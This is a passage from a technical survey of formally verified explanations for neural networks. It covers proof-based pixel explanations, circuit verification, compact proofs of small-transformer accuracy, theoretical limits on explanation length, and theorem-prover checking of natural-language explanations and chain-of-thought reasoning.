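VeriX takes much longer on larger networks. With ε at 3%, an explanation of a sign took 11 minutes for a network with two hidden layers of ten units, and more than three and a half hours for a small convolutional network. For a network with 106,416 ReLU units, Wu and colleagues switched to a verifier that calculates limits on the output without splitting any units, and an explanation took nearly two and a half hours. Such a verifier sometimes returns "unknown", and VeriX then has to keep the pixel in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain pixels it doesn't need. On the small MNIST network, the same change of verifier increased the average size of an explanation from 181 pixels to 331.

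Later programs reduce the number of queries. VeriX+, the successor described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests batches of pixels and splits a batch in two when the test fails. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction and refinement, a general technique of first trying to prove the result for a simplified version of the problem and restoring detail only where the proof fails.

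Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels in one step. That is unsafe if one tests the pixels separately, because in the toy image with ε = 0.2 each pixel passes alone but the two fail together. FAME instead calculates how much of the label's lead each pixel could use up. The toy network's lead is 0.3, the amount by which 0.8 exceeds the threshold. Each pixel can reduce it by 0.2, so one fits within the lead and two do not. In a real network these costs are upper limits on the possible damage, so freeing any group whose costs fit within the lead is safe. FAME then recalculates the limits for the remaining pixels and repeats the process. These are the averages, on a laptop processor:

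| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 seconds | 225 pixels, 8.8 seconds |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 seconds | 122 pixels, 5.6 seconds |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 seconds | 333 pixels, 5.3 seconds |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 seconds | 322 pixels, 7.4 seconds |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations may still include unnecessary pixels, which an exact verifier can remove afterwards. For the convolutional MNIST network, this step reduced the average explanation to 114 pixels and raised the total time to 34 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, on small colour photographs.

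Explanations for much larger networks can become too big to use. De Palma and colleagues give an example for a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units. The verifier timed out on so many pixels that the explanation covers a large part of the image. They propose separating the pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from those for which it reached no conclusion. In their example, the first group is small and suggests a recognisable change from one digit to another. Separating the groups makes the result easier to read and shows the effect of timeouts more openly, but it does not settle the undecided pixels.

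These results don't contradict Marques-Silva's remark, because they all concern explanations restricted to a given distance from the input, which he describes as the alternative to unrestricted ones.

### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

Each counterexample that VeriX stores is a single image showing one change that leads to a different label, but an almost identical change might not. A contrastive explanation has the same weakness, because it guarantees only that some change to its features will alter the label.

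Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define formal counterfactuals, which are stronger than contrastive explanations. A formal counterfactual specifies which features to change, what values to give them, and which features to keep, so that the classifier cannot give its original answer whatever values the other features take. In an adaptation of the paper's small example, a door opens for anyone with a key, and for anyone with both a badge and a PIN. Someone with only the badge cannot open it. The contrastive explanations are {PIN} and {key}. The formal counterfactuals are "enter the PIN and keep the badge" and "get the key". The first works with or without a key, and the second works even if the badge is lost.

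Existing tools can compute these counterfactuals in two steps. They find a changed input that gets a different answer, then compute an abductive explanation for that new input. For someone with a badge and a PIN, the explanation is {badge, PIN}, where the PIN is the change and the badge must stay the same. Ignatiev and colleagues found this practical for boosted trees and ReLU networks, without any limit on distance. Their counterfactuals generally required no more changes than those from popular tools that return a single changed input. This is another sign of progress on unrestricted explanations, though each one still depends on the same exponential search.

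### Circuits inside the network

A set of sufficient pixels shows how the network's output depends on its input, but not how the network computes that output, so it may be unfaithful, like the explanation based on debts in the loan example. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation itself by looking for circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour.

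To test a circuit, they run it while replacing the output of every other component with a substitute value, usually zero or an average. This replacement is called patching. Standard search methods remove one component at a time and leave it out if the circuit's output stays close to the full network's on a sample of images. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof, and define three guarantees:

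- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full network's for every image within ε of the chosen images.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's output on the chosen images stays within the tolerance for all substitute values that the full network could itself produce from a given range of images.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no parts to spare.

An ordinary verifier checks one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. For patching robustness, the halves receive different images, and the components outside the circuit take their values from the full network's half.

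Each circuit in the main test covered three images and their surroundings. The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. "Held" is the share of sampled circuits that later passed the verifier's check of input robustness, which all the proved circuits pass by construction.

| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled circuit | Held | Proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
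| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5, 0.2 seconds | 46.5% | 19.2, 2,971 seconds |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6, 0.3 seconds | 19.2% | 15.8, 612 seconds |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9, 0.1 seconds | 27.6% | 29.6, 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet (taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8, 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 6.8, 180 seconds |

The standard methods often missed only a few components, but most of their circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. The methods did little better on patching, where circuits found by substituting zeros or averages held in 33% to 63% of cases when the substitute values could vary.

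These percentages depend on ε and on the measure of closeness. On MNIST, when ε was raised from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held any longer, and the proved circuits grew to nearly 29 of the 31 neurons, which explains very little. In the three classification tasks, the measure compares only the score for the correct label, so a circuit could pass even if it scored another label higher. On MNIST, when Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct label to keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits held.

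Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to distinguish several meanings of minimality. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1, and six components. It combines the components' outputs by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first component outputs x₂, the second and third output x₁, the fourth and fifth output the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, and the sixth outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network computes x₂.

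The circuit {1, 2, 3} also computes x₂. Removing any one component breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not, so an algorithm that tries one removal at a time can stop before finding the smaller circuit {1}. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never breaks a circuit, and they give conditions on the two kinds of robustness that guarantee this property.

The toy example also has a circuit, {2, 4}, from which nothing can be removed, although {1} alone also reproduces the network's output exactly. Proving that a circuit is sufficient and minimal therefore doesn't determine which circuit is "the" mechanism, just as such proofs left several abductive explanations for one decision. A circuit is still better evidence about the computation than a set of pixels, because its parts do the computing.

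### Pixels and reasons

VeriX's proofs about image classifiers concern the brightness of individual pixels at fixed positions. Its explanation of a "keep right" traffic sign covers the arrow, which a person would also mention, so viewers easily mistake it for proof that the network recognised the arrow. If the camera moves slightly and the arrow shifts by one pixel, the guarantee no longer applies, even though a person would still give the same reason.

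Counterexamples seem closer to ordinary reasons, but they prove only that the network is sensitive to certain pixels. Wu and colleagues describe a handwritten "2" whose explanation includes white pixels at the bottom, without which it might be a "7", and black pixels on the left, which help to rule out a "0". They offer drawings of these alternatives, with whole strokes erased or filled in, only as intuition. An actual counterexample within 5% of the original would still look like a "2" to a person, so the story about missing strokes is the reader's interpretation.

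Proved explanations are much easier to understand when the inputs are already concepts. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that diagnoses skin disease from named features, including the type of lesion and the patient's skin tone. If skin tone appeared in a proved explanation, a dermatologist would understand at once what to worry about. In a photograph, skin tone is spread over thousands of pixels, and no single pixel represents it.

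One way to get concepts into the explanation is to divide the system into a neural part that recognises things and a symbolic part that reasons about them. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) computes abductive explanations for such systems level by level. If the inputs are independent, minimal explanations for the separate parts combine into a minimal explanation for the whole. Suppose a network labels signs and a rule makes a car slow down for road work. The upper-level explanation is that the network gave the label "road work", which a person could accept as a reason. The lower-level explanation is a set of pixels whose values guarantee that label. Neither explanation proves that a road-work sign was there. Proving that would require an exact definition of a road-work sign in terms of pixels, and engineers train networks on examples because they cannot write one.

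## Proofs built from the mechanism of a small transformer

Finding the largest of four numbers is an exactly defined task, unlike recognizing a road-work sign from its pixels, so a proof can establish how often a model gets it right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues found much shorter proofs by first working out how the models compute their answers.

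### How the model finds the largest number

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the model must output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models on this task from different random starting points. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences.

Each model has a single layer, which consists only of attention. Attention gives each number in the sequence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each number then adds something to the scores of the 64 possible answers, in proportion to its weight, and the answer with the highest score wins. Three parts of the model contribute to the scores:

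- The *QK circuit* sets the weights.
- The *OV circuit* determines what each number adds to the scores.
- The *direct path* lets the last number in the sequence affect the scores without going through attention.

Gross and colleagues concluded from the trained weights that the QK circuit gives more attention to larger numbers and that the OV circuit copies, meaning that each number mainly raises its own score. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, roughly 0 to 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

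The hardest sequences for this mechanism are those like 50, 49, 49, 49. The 50 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 49, so it has about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share 47%. Giving a number all the attention raises its score about 21.7 points above the others. Here, 50 scores only 1.5 points higher than 49, about 7% of that gap. If the other three numbers were 48, the difference would be 12.9 points.

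### From the account to a guaranteed bound

This account is only approximate, so it does not prove anything by itself. To get a proof, Gross and colleagues write a verifier, a program that calculates a number from a model's weights. They also prove that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The proof for one model consists of that general argument and a record of the calculation. The argument does not assume that the researchers' account is right, so if the account is wrong, the number may be low or even zero, but it still will not exceed the model's true accuracy.

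A simplified verifier shows how this works. Suppose the verifier can prove a limit on how much everything outside the account, such as the direct path, could reduce the winner's lead. It counts a sequence as correct only if the lead is larger than that limit. To save time, it assumes that the next-largest number fills all three other places, which is the worst case. If the numbers otherwise followed the account exactly, it would give these bounds:

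| Limit on what the account leaves out | Gap needed between the largest number and the next | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 100% |
| 5 points | 2 | 94% |
| 15 points | 3 | 88% |
| 20 points | 4 | 83% |
| 25 points | no gap is enough | 0% |

As an account leaves out more, the bound falls slowly at first and then drops to zero, because the lead can never exceed 21.7 points. The model may still be right on sequences where the verifier cannot prove it, but the verifier has to count them as errors.

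### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. These are the average results for some of them, with the number of arithmetic operations as the measure of a proof's length:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
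| Also approximate the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Approximate the attention scores as well | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Use cheaper versions of both approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. In the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, a mixture of 20 and 30 cannot do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The verifier therefore needs to check only the largest number, the last number and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order, which has little effect on the result because the order hardly matters to these models.

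The shorter proofs use more of the account. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the verifier can treat all numbers far below the largest as one group and assume the most harmful contribution any of them could make. But taking each part's worst case separately can produce impossible combinations. Suppose one part adds 10 points when the largest number is 30 and nothing when it is 31. Another part subtracts between 9 and 11 points when the largest number is 30 and changes the score by at most 1 when it is 31. The total is never below −1, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −11, gives −11, which would require the largest number to be 31 and 30 at once. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this underestimate by moving the second part's average effect for each largest number into the first part before taking minimums. Without this step, the 70.2% bound would have been 34.9%.

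They also count how many numbers one would still need to describe the model's behaviour if a proof's assumptions were correct. The first strategy assumes nothing, so it needs 64 scores for each of the 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The second needs about 2¹⁴, because a few small tables determine all the scores. The verifier has to check every entry in a table unless the entries follow a known pattern, in which case it can replace them with a short formula and a limit on how far they depart from it. This shortens the proof, and a closer fit gives a tighter bound.

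The results support this, though not conclusively. Among proofs that used the same simple pattern for the attention scores, models that fitted the pattern better tended to have higher bounds. Gross and colleagues also found no computationally efficient way to bound the copying step, which is one of the parts they say they do not fully understand. A proof is evidence for an account of the mechanism only if it is both short and tight, because running the model on every sequence gives the highest bound without requiring any understanding.

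### How small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers. In their product, the simple pattern is about 600 times larger than the next component, so using the pattern alone leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately, without multiplying them in full, would take less computation, but the verifier would then have to limit the combined effect of four sets of errors. When Gross and colleagues tried this and assumed the worst combination, the limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

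This can happen because each entry in these products is a sum of 32 terms. If 32 errors of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about √32, or 5.7. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 32. The worst case is therefore about 6 times the typical one after one multiplication and about 180 times after three. In the simplified verifier, raising a 1-point limit 25-fold was enough to reduce the guarantee from 100% to zero.

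Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If they are right, the problem will get worse with every layer, even if researchers fully understand the main mechanism. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with guarantees about typical behaviour.

### Addition, permutations and larger models

Most transformers also contain layers of non-linear units, called MLP layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to a model with 512 such units. The model adds two numbers a and b on a clock with 59 hours. Researchers already knew that it represents numbers as angles and gives the highest score to the correct sum, but they had checked what the MLP layer does only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each unit acts like one rectangle under a curve, and that together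 the rectangles approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, k is a frequency that the model has learned, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. For the four frequencies in the main model, the approximation's actual error was 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues used the weights to prove upper bounds of 48% to 70% on this error without trying every input. They attribute the difference to errors in neighbouring rectangles that partly cancel in a way they cannot calculate efficiently. The bounds are tight enough to give the account some support, but they limit only the error of one step and do not guarantee any level of accuracy.

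Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival accounts. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. According to one earlier account, the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them. According to another, its units respond to families of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. They found further structure that connects the two accounts and used it to build a verifier. The verifier constructs an ideal network that follows their account exactly. Because this network is symmetric, the correct answer has the same lead over the other answers for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so a single run is enough to check it. The verifier then counts the pairs for which that lead is larger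 than the greatest possible difference between the outputs of the ideal network and the real one.

The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to try every pair. For about half of the networks the bound was zero, and many of these networks lacked part of the structure that the account describes. A verifier built from the account based on families gave a bound of zero for every network. This does not refute that account, because turning an informal account into a verifier involves choices that can make the bound much weaker.

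However, the earlier evidence for that account was weak. Its proponents had altered the networks' internal values and found that the outputs changed roughly as expected. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that could not work as the account describes, and the results still seemed to support the account. A short proof with a high bound is therefore stronger evidence for an account than such experiments, but a failed proof is only weak evidence against it.

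All these proofs concern one-layer networks and tasks with exact answers. The circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked with verifiers also came from small networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, gives up worst-case proof, as Gross and colleagues had suggested. Its method estimates a wide network's average error from the weights, with less computation than running the network on random inputs. But the estimate can be wrong, and these networks had random weights, so they contained no learned mechanism to explain.

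### How short a complete explanation can be

Even researchers who fully understood a model might be unable to describe it briefly. Two recent papers derive limits that, unlike the impossibility results for importance rankings, apply to every form of explanation. Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats the model f and its explanation g as functions that give an output for every input. The central theorem is that if g has lower complexity than f, the two must differ on at least one input. If they never differed, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and f could not have the higher complexity.

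The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it concerns the shortest program, not the size of the network. The models that find the largest number have 8,320 weights. If one of them were always right, a one-line program would reproduce all its answers, though not the way it computes them. The average model is wrong on about 13,000 sequences, or 0.08% of cases, so "it outputs the largest number" is a good explanation of its behaviour, but a complete description has to include those mistakes.

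Rao also tries to prove how large the error must be, but some of these results fail as stated. One of them is that any simpler explanation must have some error on average. Suppose the loan program behaves erratically for applicants over 200 years old and follows its three checks for everyone else. An explanation that gives only the three checks is simpler, and its average error is zero because no applicant is over 200.

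Another theorem, about a random yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no variables, is false. It implies that an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation that stores 60% of the table, and gives whichever answer is more common in the rest for all other inputs, is wrong on at most half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of inputs. The proof overestimates how quickly one term shrinks. The same argument works for large n if the explanation is no longer than about 18% of the table.

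Rao shows that, for smooth functions, the length of explanation needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao also claims that every explanation of limited length has some minimum error, but this could hold only for the hardest smooth functions. A constant function, for example, is smooth and has a perfect one-line explanation.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is "completely faithful". An explanation is completely faithful in their sense if a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities from it to any precision. This condition covers the model's internal values only if they are counted as outputs.

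Let x be a question, y the right answer, Q(y|x) the probability that the model gives it, and |e| the length of the explanation in bits. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model. The theorem is then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The proof constructs a description of the answer y. A program can use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible answer, and a code of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits then picks out the right one. The more probable the answer, the shorter the code. The explanation and the code together describe y, so they cannot be shorter than its shortest description. The remaining logarithm is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. For example, if the shortest program for an answer has 1,000 bits and the model gives that answer a probability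 of 2⁻¹⁰, the code takes about 10 bits. After the logarithm is also subtracted, the explanation needs about 970 bits, apart from the constant.

The argument works, but the theorem sets no useful minimum for short answers such as "approve" or "refuse". A program can always print the answer directly, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y. The theorem also sets no useful minimum when an answer is complex only because it is random. A model that predicts 1,000 coin tosses has a short complete explanation, "each side has a probability of one half", and the model's uncertainty accounts for all 1,000 bits. The theorem matters for long, complex answers that the model predicts with confidence, such as a text it has memorized.

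The theorem also does not add up the complexity of many short answers. A complete description of a model that has memorized a million phone numbers would have to contain them all, but because each number is short, applying the inequality to one question at a time does not show this. Rao's theorem does cover such a model.

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. By their estimate of reading speed, a person would need about four years without a break to read the weights of a model with a billion parameters. Reading the 8,320 weights of a model that finds the largest number would take about 17 minutes, but the reader would probably understand nothing. They conclude that regulators should assume that explanations of AI are never completely faithful. That is reasonable for complete descriptions of a chatbot's behaviour but goes too far for explanations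 in general. They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover partial faithfulness, and nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task to see how strict the limit is.

### Correct explanations that claim less

An explanation of one decision can be short and correct because it does not describe the whole model. "An income below $40,000 guarantees a refusal" is true of every applicant it covers and leaves open what happens to the others. Neither theorem applies to such a statement, because Rao's concerns explanations that predict an output for every input, and Suzuki and Wang's concerns explanations that give the exact probabilities of the model's answers for every applicant. US lending rules require reasons of this limited kind, so neither theorem shows that a lender cannot comply. Rao also argues that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole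 model.

A bound on accuracy also claims less than a complete description of the model. "This model is right on at least 95.31% of sequences" fits in one sentence because many different models satisfy it. The bound allows up to about 790,000 mistakes, although the average model makes only about 13,000, and it doesn't identify which sequences the model gets wrong. The proof takes about 34 million operations, which is far too many for a person to follow, but a computer can check them. The two theorems limit the length of complete descriptions but not of proofs.

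## Explanations in plain English checked by theorem provers and solvers

A computer could check the proofs in the previous sections because decision trees, neural networks and the task of finding the largest number all have exact definitions. An explanation in English first has to be translated into formulas. Researchers now use language models for the translation and programs such as the proof assistant Isabelle and the solver Z3 for the checking. The result therefore depends on the language model's translation, and often on premises that the model adds because they are missing from the explanation.

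### The couple on the park bench

Explanation-Refiner, the system that Quan and colleagues used to verify the violin explanation, counts an explanation as valid if it and the premise together entail the hypothesis. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, Faithful-Refiner, which keeps this definition but improves the translation into logic and the repair of failed explanations. "Faithful" refers to that translation, not to how any model reaches its answers. Both systems take human-written explanations from public datasets.

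In one example, the premise describes a man and a woman sitting on a park bench with newlyweds behind them, and the hypothesis is "People outside". The explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park, which most readers would accept at once.

A language model first parses each sentence to find its subject, verb and object. Then it writes the formulas:

| Text | Formula |
|---|---|
| Premise | Man(x) ∧ Woman(y) ∧ ParkBench(z) ∧ Newlyweds(w) ∧ Sit(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z) ∧ Behind(w, z) |
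| Explanation | ∃x, y, z. Man(x) ∧ Woman(y) ∧ Park(z) ∧ At(x, z) ∧ At(y, z) |
| Hypothesis | ∃x. People(x) ∧ Outside(x) |

The formula for the premise represents the act of sitting as a thing, e, and has separate parts for who is sitting (the "agents") and what they are sitting on (the "patient"). A prover can then ignore the parts it doesn't need, such as the newlyweds.

Isabelle passes the formulas to several automatic theorem provers, which search for a proof of the hypothesis. If they find none, the language model writes a proof sketch, a list of intermediate claims, and the provers try to prove each claim separately. To prepare the sketch, the model lists the if-then relations in the explanation, and an algebra program derives more from them. For example, from "if it is raining, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, kids cannot play outside", it derives "if it is raining, kids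 cannot play outside".

In the park example, the provers can show that there is a man and a woman, but not that any person is outside, because no formula connects "man" with "people" or "park" with "outside". Isabelle reports the failed step, and the language model uses the report to rewrite the explanation.

Two new sentences would complete the proof: a man is a person, and anyone who sits on a park bench is outside. The provers could then conclude from the premise that a person is outside. They would not need the original explanation, and the system deletes any sentence that its proof does not use.

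The model might instead add that a man is a person and that anyone at a park is outside. Isabelle would accept this repair too, and it keeps the original explanation, but the resulting proof doesn't depend on the premise. The formula for the explanation states that some man and some woman are at some park, without identifying them as the couple on the bench. Together with the two new sentences, it entails that a person is outside, even if the couple in the premise are on a sofa at home.

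### Premises that people leave out

Quan and colleagues give a complete repair from the earlier system. The premise is that a woman in glasses is looking through a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book". The explanation changed twice before Isabelle accepted it:

| Round | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. | no proof |
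| 1 | Another word for a woman is "lady". Photo albums are a kind of book. | no proof |
| 2 | The same two sentences, and: a woman who is perusing a photo album is with a book. | proof |

The first version was a good explanation for a person, but the proof also required statements that "woman" and "lady" mean the same here and that someone who looks through an album is "with" it. The final version is complete, although its third sentence adds almost nothing for a human reader.

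Some proofs fail only because of word choice. In another example, the premise describes a bartender dressed in black, and the hypothesis is "A person in black". The second version of the explanation stated that a person wearing black is in black. The proof failed because the premise's formula used the symbol "Dress" and the rule used "Wearing", which Isabelle treats as unrelated. The system changed "wearing" to "dressed in", and the proof succeeded.

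A failed search therefore does not show that an explanation is wrong. The provers here may find nothing before they reach their time limit, which was 65 seconds in the 2024 system. By contrast, when a solver explained a decision tree, it produced a counterexample for every feature it had to keep.

### Trying to prove "False"

A repair could make a proof succeed by introducing a contradiction, since contradictory premises entail every conclusion. To check for this, Faithful-Refiner replaces the hypothesis with "False", a statement that can never be true, and runs the provers to see whether they can derive it. If they can, the premises contradict each other, and the language model has to revise them.

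Suppose an explanation states that all animals are mammals, and that frogs are animals but not mammals. If the premise mentions a frog, the provers can derive "False" in a few steps, because the frog would have to be both a mammal and not a mammal. If the premise mentions only a dog, they cannot, because all the statements would be true in a world without frogs. The explanation is then consistent and passes the test, even though it is false that all animals are mammals.

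The test also gives less assurance than a SAT solver that finds a situation in which all the premises are true. No program can decide, for every set of formulas with "all" and "some", whether the set is consistent. If the provers fail to derive "False", the premises may still contain a contradiction that the provers missed.

### Repair rates in 2025

Quan and colleagues tested Faithful-Refiner on 100 examples from each of three datasets, with up to ten rounds of repair. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the four language models they tried:

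| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 1 | 41% | 95% | 1.50 |
| QASC (science questions) | usually 2 | 17% | 90% | 2.53 |
| WorldTree (elementary science) | 1 to 16 | 7% | 73% | 3.55 |

With the same language model, the older Explanation-Refiner ended at 69%, 38% and 31%. All four models date from 2024, so current models would probably translate and repair more explanations successfully.

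Explanations fail at first because they omit obvious premises, as the photo-album example did, and because language models write formulas with syntax errors that Isabelle cannot parse. Without the stage that corrects these errors, the share of e-SNLI explanations that were initially valid fell from 41% to 28%. The low initial rates therefore do not mean that people usually explain things badly.

Detailed feedback matters most for long explanations. When Quan and colleagues told the language model only whether a proof had succeeded, not which step had failed, the final rate on WorldTree fell from 73% to 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 56% to 17% for GPT-4o.

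Faithful-Refiner prompts the language model to check each "all" and "some" in the formulas against world knowledge. In another experiment, removing this check changed DeepSeek-V3's final rates by at most three points, although human reviewers then found more wrong quantifiers. A prover cannot detect that "all" should have been "some", and an overly strong formula often makes a proof easier.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

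In one WorldTree example, the hypothesis is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. One of the ten sentences in the original explanation was that a wildfire is when a forest catches fire, but the provers could not connect this to the "forest fire" in the hypothesis. One round of repair added the sentence "A forest fire is a kind of wildfire", and the proof succeeded.

The proof depends on another sentence, "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment", which the language model translated as

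∀x, y, z. [NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z)] → ∃e. [Leave(e) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z)]

The formula omits the word "can", so it means that if there is any natural disaster, every animal leaves every environment. For example, it implies that if there is a forest fire in Canada, penguins leave Antarctica. The formula for the hypothesis also omits "cause" and means only that the deer dies or leaves. The English explanation is reasonable and the formal proof is correct, but the proof doesn't establish the claim made in English.

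Human reviewers checked the 2024 system's repaired explanations for false statements. They found none in e-SNLI or WorldTree, and in QASC only 1.82% of the explanations GPT-4 had repaired contained any. Most were overgeneralizations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false of snakes. This is encouraging, but the reviewers judged only the English sentences, so a bad translation of a true sentence, as in the forest-fire example, would not have counted as an error.

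The two science datasets also used correct answers as their hypotheses. Given a wrong answer, the same loop would search for premises that entail it. Such premises always exist, because "if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis" is enough. The experiments did not measure how often the language model would supply a false premise to complete a proof of a false hypothesis.

### Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

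When a language model answers a question for a user, nobody has confirmed the answer in advance. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that checks each step of such a chain with Z3. It keeps a growing set of accepted formulas and classifies each new step by its relation to them:

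| Relation | What the solver finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | The accepted formulas and the negated step cannot all be true. | The step passes. |
| Contradicted | The accepted formulas and the step cannot all be true. | The step fails. |
| Neither | Both combinations are possible. | A language model looks for missing premises. |

The step passes if the language model finds premises that entail it and are consistent with the accepted formulas. Otherwise VeriCoT labels it ungrounded. A step also fails if the language model cannot translate it.

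In the paper's main example, a document states that a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether he qualifies in 2023, and the chain has four steps:

| Step | Formula | Premise added | Its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same formula | the question |
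| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x, y. age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x) | common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x. [age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ x lives with a parent] → Qualifies(x) | the same rule with age(x, 2023) < 21 | the document |
| Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(charlie) | none | |

For example, after the first step, the accepted formulas give Charlie's birth year but not his age, so they neither entail nor contradict the second step, that he is at most 18. The language model then supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With it, the formulas entail the step, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. The last step needs no new premise because the accepted formulas already entail it.

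If the last step had been that Charlie does not qualify, it would have been contradicted, because the accepted formulas entail that he does. If the document had lacked the rule about benefits, the third step would have been ungrounded.

Feng and colleagues give another example of a contradiction, but it does not fit their definitions. They write that if the second step had claimed "Charlie is at most 15", the system would report it as inconsistent because the age premise contradicts it. But that premise sets only an upper limit of 18. The claim is consistent with the premise, since an age of 15 satisfies both, but the premise does not entail it, since Charlie could be 17. A contradiction would require a lower limit, such as the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

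The distinction matters because a contradicted step fails immediately, but when a step is merely unsupported, a language model looks for premises that would support it. One such premise is that anyone born in 2005 is at most 15 in 2023. This is false, but it entails the step and contradicts none of the accepted formulas, so the solver would accept it, and only a separate judgment about the premise could keep the error out.

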